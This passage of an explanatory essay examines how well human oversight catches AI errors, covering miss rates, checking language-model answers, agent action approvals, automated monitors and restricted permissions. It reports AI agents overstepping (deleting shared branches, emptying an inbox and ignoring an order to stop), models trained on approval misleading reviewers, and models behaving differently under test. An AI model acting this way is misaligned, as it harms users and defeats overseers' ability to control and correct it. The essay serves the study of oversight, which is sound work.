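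Another reply, from Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), is that people can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision or treating the person affected with dignity. That is a good reason to have an official hear a benefits claim, but it doesn't apply to the reactor, where the operator is there to stop bad feed rates.

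Green wants agencies to justify human oversight rather than simply remove it. Before adopting an algorithm, they would have to show that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit the case for public approval. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the system.

### No legal limit on the miss rate

Article 14, the FDA's guidance, and the aviation and nuclear scales set no maximum miss rate. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but Article 14 gives no numerical threshold for this. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button and a training record exist, or could demand an experiment that tests whether people catch wrong recommendations. The checklist requires far fewer resources, and nearly all the weak checks described so far could pass it.

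The closest existing figures are the 0.1 limit for ordinary alarm functions and the 90 and 99 per cent thresholds for drivers in ISO 26262, but none was designed for machine-learning advice. Copying one into law would be a mistake because the reactor's operator catches obvious errors far more often than plausible ones. The company could therefore meet a 10 per cent limit on missed errors by planting mostly obvious ones, such as misplaced decimal points.

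A regulator could instead require each company to declare the miss rate it relies on and to justify the test and the choice of planted errors. The reactor's company would have to declare a miss rate below one in two, and an inspector could ask to see the 30 planted errors.

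## Can a person check the answers of general-purpose AI?

The model at the invented reactor recommends a single feed rate, and a chemist can work out afterwards whether it was dangerous. Suppose the company replaces the model with a large language model. The operator can now ask why the temperature is drifting, how to restart after a trip or whether a new raw material is safe, and may get several pages in reply. The operator still decides what to act on, but the engineers can no longer easily determine the operator's miss rate.

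### Why there is no defined set of demands

To measure a miss rate, engineers need a rule for what counts as a single recommendation and which recommendations are hazardous. They have such a rule when the recommendation is a feed rate, but not when it is a three-page restart plan.

Suppose every dangerous plan contains two dangerous errors, and the operator has a 10 per cent chance of missing each. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The operator's risk reduction factor is therefore 10 if the engineers count errors and about 5 if they count plans. Long answers often contain several errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes 16 AI-written proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed and contained a total of 24 separate errors.

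Whether an error is hazardous also depends on how someone uses the answer. A wrong boiling point may be harmless in a training leaflet but cause an explosion in a restart plan.

Engineers can't list the possible errors in advance either. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this follows from the design of AI agents, which must handle many uses without step-by-step instructions. A test with planted errors therefore covers only the kinds somebody thought of. If a tenth of the hazardous errors are of a kind nobody foresaw, and the operator misses all of those and 5 per cent of the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5 per cent. Even an operator who caught every foreseen error would reduce hazardous errors only by a factor of 10. If the unforeseen share were a third, the reduction would be at most a factor of 3. Engineers have no good way to estimate that share.

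A person could test the model on trial questions to see what mistakes it makes. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may make different mistakes in a trial than in practice. Models can also excel at hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones, so success on difficult questions is weak evidence that a model will answer easy ones correctly.

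For some answers, people can't agree on what counts as an error. Tan notes that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether engineering work meets its requirement. A test of the operator then has no agreed answer to score against.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many attempts, but anyone can confirm 89 and 97 with one multiplication. Similarly, an engineer can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. A person can be a strong safety barrier for such answers even if the model is far better at mathematics.

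| Answer | How a person can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, where the result fits back into the equation | Substitute the result | Whether the equation describes the real plant |
| Calculation with no such shortcut | Repeat it, preferably by another method | Mistakes in assumptions that both methods share |
| Piece of code | Read it and run tests | Inputs nobody tested and requirements nobody wrote down |
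| Long report | Look up each claim in its source | Facts the report omits |
| Medical plan | Compare it with the patient, the records and the guidelines | Whether another plan would have worked better |

Each claim in a report may be easy to check, but checking them all is slow. If a report makes 200 factual claims and each takes three minutes to look up, the reviewer needs ten hours. If two of those claims are false and dangerous, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has only a 19 per cent chance of checking at least one of the two. Even with perfect judgement, this reviewer reduces the risk by a factor of 1.2. Choosing the claims that could do the most harm would help, if the reviewer can recognise them. Looking up claims will not reveal a hazard that the report never mentions.

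A medical plan is even harder to check. A doctor can quickly see that a dose exceeds the limit, but choosing between surgery and waiting is a matter of judgement. The patient's later health doesn't show whether the choice was right, because a patient who gets worse might have got worse under any plan. The doctors in the trials described earlier had an easier task, since each written case had a known diagnosis, and they still missed many wrong answers.

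### How people judge a model's answers

Recent experiments with the general public give even lower factors than most experiments with professionals. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult a chatbot while answering reasoning questions. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. As a barrier against the wrong answers, they had a factor of about 1.25.

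PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another experiment by the same researchers, with 450 participants. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the other half. Even with the bonus and feedback, checking reduced the wrong advice people accepted by a factor of only about 1.7.

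A reviewer who isn't sure can also stop and ask someone else, so the willingness to say "I don't know" is part of the barrier. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

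In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When people gained or lost 10 cents per answer, those with AI were right 17 per cent of the time but still declined only 2 per cent of the time.

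These people could not look at the film, and trivia is a poor substitute for a restart plan. The result is still a reason for caution about asking staff to "escalate if unsure", because a fluent answer can stop them from feeling unsure.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether experience with a bad model makes people wary. Students discussed five questions with a language model, which argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The experimenters then measured how often the model persuaded students in the fifth.

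| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The model sometimes argued for the right answer in the fifth conversation, so these figures are not miss rates. But without feedback, the students showed no sign of noticing that the model was always wrong. People in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of these two-option questions right, so most students probably couldn't judge the arguments on their merits.

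Feedback helped here, although it made people miss more targets in the prevalence experiments. The results probably differ because this model was wrong every time, rather than once in 10,000 cases.

Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with the model persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer. A reviewer who is unsure about an answer will naturally ask the model to defend it, and may be persuaded without becoming better informed.

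### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems and people at changing British participants' views on political issues. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

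Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

An engineer can't use these results to estimate how often a reviewer would miss an error, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade and political opinions have no correct answer to check against. The results do suggest a simple precaution, which is to limit the length of an answer so that the reviewer has time to check its claims. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that offers little protection when an operator approves a plan within minutes.

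### Does training on human approval make errors harder to see?

Developers often train language models on human ratings to produce answers people approve of. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the training, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one reading test, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in another, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

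Others cited the study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explains that the training software cut each text to about a tenth of its usual length, so the model could seldom find the right answer. The program that scored the answers during training had no access to the text, so the model could improve its score only by sounding convincing.

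When Chandna and colleagues gave both programs the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the score. They repeated only one of the three tests and used no human reviewers. The original team replied that cutting texts short is common in training software and that real reviewers also lack time to read long sources.

The reviewers did approve those wrong answers, so the miss rates are real for two small, now-obsolete models. But the study can't establish that normal training raises miss rates by a similar amount. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

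### When the checker is wrong

In experiments so far, the experimenters have known the right answer. On questions at the edge of human knowledge, the person checking the AI's answer may be the one who is mistaken.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The team had at first marked several of these correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle mistakes, which the experts found on closer inspection.

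Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that flaws in the benchmarks, including wrong reference answers, accounted for 63 per cent of the error cases that experts audited.

A person who overrules a general-purpose model can add errors. Suppose the model is wrong on 2 problems in 100 and the expert is wrong on 5 different ones. They disagree on 7 problems, and the expert is wrong on 5 of those. If the expert's answer is always used, errors rise from 2 to 5. The check is useful only if a disagreement leads the expert to look for evidence that can settle it, such as a measurement or a calculation by a different method.

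Asking the model to think again does not show whether its answer is correct. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, although the question contains no information about the problem. A mistaken expert could therefore lead a model to change a correct answer and take the change as confirmation of their own view.

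The mistakes that remain in a good model's work are also harder to find. Chandra and colleagues describe errors by weaker models that an expert would have spotted, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one case it took the starting data from a relevant paper instead of the question, so an expert who read only the calculation would have found nothing wrong.

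### Proofs, tests and second models

If people check answers poorly, a company can have software do part of the checking. The person then has less to check, but what remains can be difficult.

**Machine-checked proofs** are the strongest substitute for checking an answer directly. In a language such as Lean, a small program verifies every step of a proof. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions cannot be wrong unless the checking program is. The reviewer doesn't have to follow a hundred-page proof, but still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

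Suppose someone proves that a valve opens whenever the pressure is both above 10 bar and below 5 bar. The proof is correct but useless, because the pressure can never be both. Real cases are harder to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of formal problems, including statements that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions. In a project on the theory of gases, a human reviewer caught a statement that was only trivially true.

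Human review of the mathematics can also need correcting. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no surviving confirmed substantive error in the main results of ten advances, but it had to correct an assessment by one of its own reviewers.

Engineers can use the same division of labour for designs. In Tan's example of an aircraft wing spar, an AI-written program for the shape passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable, but there was no evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the workflow referred that question to an engineer instead of recording a pass.

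Tests play a similar role for code, with weaker guarantees. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), tests written by AI tend to run and pass but are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes its tests.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs planted in a test. For bugs that broke a convention of the field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the bug and the model. One such bug made a program call for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. Nothing in the code reveals this mistake, so a person has to know the maintenance rule and write it down.

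**A second model** can be an excellent filter for wrong answers. In *QED* (2026), a model accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. If the other 197 were all wrong and the trials were independent, this would support the estimate that the model accepts fewer than 1.5 per cent of wrong proofs, reducing their number by a factor of about 65. Neither assumption is safe, since the candidates came from only 18 projects and some of the rejected proofs may have been correct. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), another model judge reported errors in 29 proofs. Experts confirmed 26 of the errors and found the other three proofs correct.

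AI models used to check other models' answers have missed serious errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof in which GPT-6 Pro had repaired an earlier error. Three AI reviews found no problems, but a specialised checker called OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI papers that had passed the company's internal review, though their main conclusions still held.

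Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct until someone has measured how often the models are wrong together. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies, and another in which models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

The human can also lose independence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. The AI had read computer code that one scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened. Another scientist thought a criticism seemed correct but had not read all the code. Comments on two other criticisms mention using Claude Code, an AI tool, to check them. If a person relies on AI to check an AI's answers, a safety case should count the person and the AI as one barrier.

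### When a human check could earn measurable credit

According to Tan, a statistical guarantee on AI output requires that the same kind of task recurs, the model and its settings stay fixed, and trusted answers are available for comparison. A human check has the same requirements. The engineers must also define which errors are hazardous, and the reviewer needs enough time and some evidence beyond the model's own argument.

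The reactor's company could meet these conditions by limiting the language model to filling in a restart form with eight settings and naming the instrument reading behind each one. The operator would compare the readings with the instruments before approving the form. A demand would then be a form with at least one setting that would push the temperature past its limit.

The engineers could collect wrong forms from this version of the model, have two chemists separately confirm that each is dangerous, and hide 30 of them in ordinary work. As before, the result would support a factor of 2 if the operator missed no more than 10. Changing the model's instructions would suspend the credit, just as updating the model does.

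A similar test works for machine-checked proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests rechecking a random sample of the reviewers' comparisons between formal statements and their intended meaning, to measure how often the reviewers err. Catching 29 mistranslated statements in a row would support a factor of 10 for that step.

The credit would apply only to the form or the comparison, not to the model in general. If the operator asked the same model an open question, the safety case would have to use a factor of 1 for the answer, even if the operator read it carefully.

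## Does approving an AI agent's actions prevent harm?

A language model that only answers questions leaves every action to the person. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, so it can run programs, edit files, send messages or buy things. Suppose the company that runs the reactor has an agent tidy its maintenance records. The agent may read hundreds of files, write a program to sort them and delete the duplicates. To keep a person in charge, the software can wait for approval before each step, which is the confirmation arrangement from the first section repeated many times an hour.

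Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which 59 per cent of developers used agents.

### What the approver sees

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. The user reads the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

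To judge the command, the user needs to know what it will do, whether the task calls for it, who else it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The text of the command may show none of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. It looks like a routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The paper also analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information.

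Even a clear command can be hard to judge. One Anthropic user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anyone approving the deletion would need to know which branches colleagues still wanted.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

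### Why the approval rate says little

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most requests are probably harmless.

Like the override rate at the reactor, this figure alone can't show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 per cent, and one who never reads anything approves 100 per cent.

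Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, which suggests that they engage when there is something to discuss. But a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users pay too little attention to commands.

Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions use it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

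That is a move from confirmation to override, and a person who is watching can't stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how much harm users prevent.

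Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not reliably review its actions closely before approving them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among that half, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the code it delivers.

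Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review the remaining requests less closely. So did the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they provide no evidence that people save their attention for the work that matters most.

### What approvers catch

A miss rate requires known dangerous requests, and two experiments from 2026 supply them.

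Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, which gives them a risk reduction factor of 1.16 as a barrier.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate model that blocks actions which look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The published counts allow a full comparison:

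| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 11 per cent of the commands, so it reduced the number that got through by a factor of about 9. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If every request had gone to both, the testers would have reduced the check's misses by a factor of about 1.05.

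The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work may do better. Anthropic also ran the study to justify a change to its own product. The automated check has been the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers since August 2026. An earlier test used 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

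The second experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), was independent of the AI companies. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40 per cent of the seven, a 2.5-fold reduction compared with allowing them all.

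One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and 88 per cent of participants approved. Participants approved 32 per cent of the other six. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read a plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved, instead of a command. It may also have helped that more than a third of the requests were out of scope, since it is easier to stay suspicious then than when one request in thousands is bad.

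### The limit on attention

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to judge. The approver spends 100 minutes a day on one such agent and five hours on three. If a proper check means spending two minutes opening and reading a script, even one agent takes six hours and 40 minutes.

If 200 requests are spread over an eight-hour day, one arrives every 2.4 minutes, about four times the rate the EEMUA guide suggests for alarms. People respond by spending less time on each. Yan's participants took 142 seconds over their 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that pace, a person would get through 200 requests in 26 minutes, with time to read a sentence of each but not to investigate any.

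Accuracy also falls as requests accumulate. The testers in Anthropic's study rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An approver with 200 requests in one session would reach that point a quarter of the way through.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the problem is more fundamental than fatigue. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI systems wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge of the task that reliable oversight requires.

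Direct evidence supports part of the argument. As earlier sections described, people who use automation follow wrong advice and lose track of the situation. Programmers who supervise agents report feeling distant from the code they have to review, and some treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do. The testers' falling catch rate fits the claim that attention declines within a session.

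The claim of lasting damage requires more inference. Mitchell and colleagues support it with studies of other activities, including one in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. That study didn't measure whether anyone got worse at catching an agent's errors. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant to lost skill, but their results conflict.

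The slogan also conflates the effects of approving an agent's actions with the effects of delegating work to it. A programmer who hands all the coding to an agent loses practice whether or not they have to approve its actions, so any damage comes mainly from delegating the work.

The most speculative step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever is smooth and easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce more of it, which would weaken scrutiny further. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because a hundred hurried clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants.

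One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is slight evidence that people do adapt, though no one has shown that the interruptions prevented harm.

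### A safety case that relied on oversight

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned in part that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from severely damaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional skill at concealment. Tests suggested that the model lacked this skill.

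In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months reviewing the safety case. They concluded, for five reasons, that it had not justified its reliance on human oversight.

- DeepMind did not specify the oversight: who reviews what, with what authority, and how fast they can intervene.
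- Ordinary oversight has failed with people. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.
- AI differs from employees. It works faster, produces more than people can review, and may repeat one error across many copies.
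- Companies have a financial incentive to relax oversight, and trust in a system tends to grow.
- Reviewers are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

If 20 copies of an agent make the same dangerous request to 20 different people, and each person independently catches nine in ten such requests, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one person approves it.

DeepMind had already listed several of these weaknesses, and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. Their objections show a gap in the argument but do not show that Gemini would have caused harm. Still, the safety case relied on a human check without giving a measured rate of how often that check fails to catch problems.

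### Fewer approvals and narrower permissions

Defenders of human approval can reply that nobody should have to approve 200 actions a day. For example, *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents read files and edit the user's own project without asking. They need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job. By default, every write outside the project prompts a request, partly because it could change the agent's own permissions.

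Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the approver's workload. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 200 actions a day would include one or two irreversible ones, and the approver could spend five minutes on each. The estimate is rough because it comes from a model that classified each action in isolation.

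Selective approval needs a filter to choose which requests the approver sees, and the filter can miss dangerous ones. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting data, and it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. If a filter lets 14 per cent of dangerous actions skip the approver, and the approver allows 40 per cent of the rest, 48 per cent get through, so the two together roughly halve the number of dangerous actions.

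Fewer requests also don't guarantee closer attention. Some of Yan's participants set a rule in advance for each kind of consequence ("always allow", "ask me" or "never"), which cut their requests from 18 to about 11. They chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of the rules, but when asked about out-of-scope actions, they approved 67 per cent of them. People who were asked about every action approved only 40 per cent. Perhaps setting the rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. A day of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment may understate the benefit of selective approval.

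Other measures change what the agent can do, or what happens afterwards:

| Measure | Does it work if the approver accepts everything? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Yes, if the approver cannot widen them | Blocks some useful work |
| Reversible actions | Yes, if someone notices the damage in time | Cannot recall leaked data or a sent message |
| Automated check | Yes | Shares some blind spots with the approver |
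| Approval of consequential steps only | No | Needs a reliable way to pick them out |
| Review of the plan | No | The agent may depart from it |
| Review of a sample afterwards | No, it relies on a later reviewer | Finds harm after it has happened |

Restricted permissions are the nearest equivalent to the reactor's automatic trip. An agent confined to one folder, with no passwords or internet access, cannot publish the company's files even if someone approves the action. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Narrower access would have prevented that without anyone having to notice the error.

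The restriction must also be one that users cannot loosen. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without their approval each time, and nearly half of active users of its command-line version have written rules that allow any command or the practical equivalent. Restrictions also take effort, because somebody must configure each new tool the agent needs.

Making actions reversible is easy for some work. Programmers keep past versions of their files, so they can undo a bad edit within a project. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval requests should state whether an action can be undone and how. Read-only access can also cause irreversible harm, because a private message can't be made private again once its contents have gone elsewhere. Yet nearly all respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to let agents read than write.

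Approving a whole plan gives a person a single decision with more context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for this kind of approval, and others that let the person edit an action before approving it. Sampling an agent's actions requires a record of them, and only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu's survey kept or audited one. A small sample, like the audit of approvals at the reactor, will usually miss rare harm.

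If an agent makes four dangerous requests a year and the approver misses them as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 3.5 get through. Training that halved the approver's miss rate would reduce this to 1.7. Permissions that made three of the four impossible would reduce it to 0.9 without any improvement in the approver.

### An inbox that an agent began to empty

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

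She had asked for confirmation and the power to override, and neither worked. Her request for confirmation was an instruction that the model could fail to follow. An approval step protects someone only if separate software blocks the action until the person answers. Giving the model permission to read messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox even while she was away from her desk.
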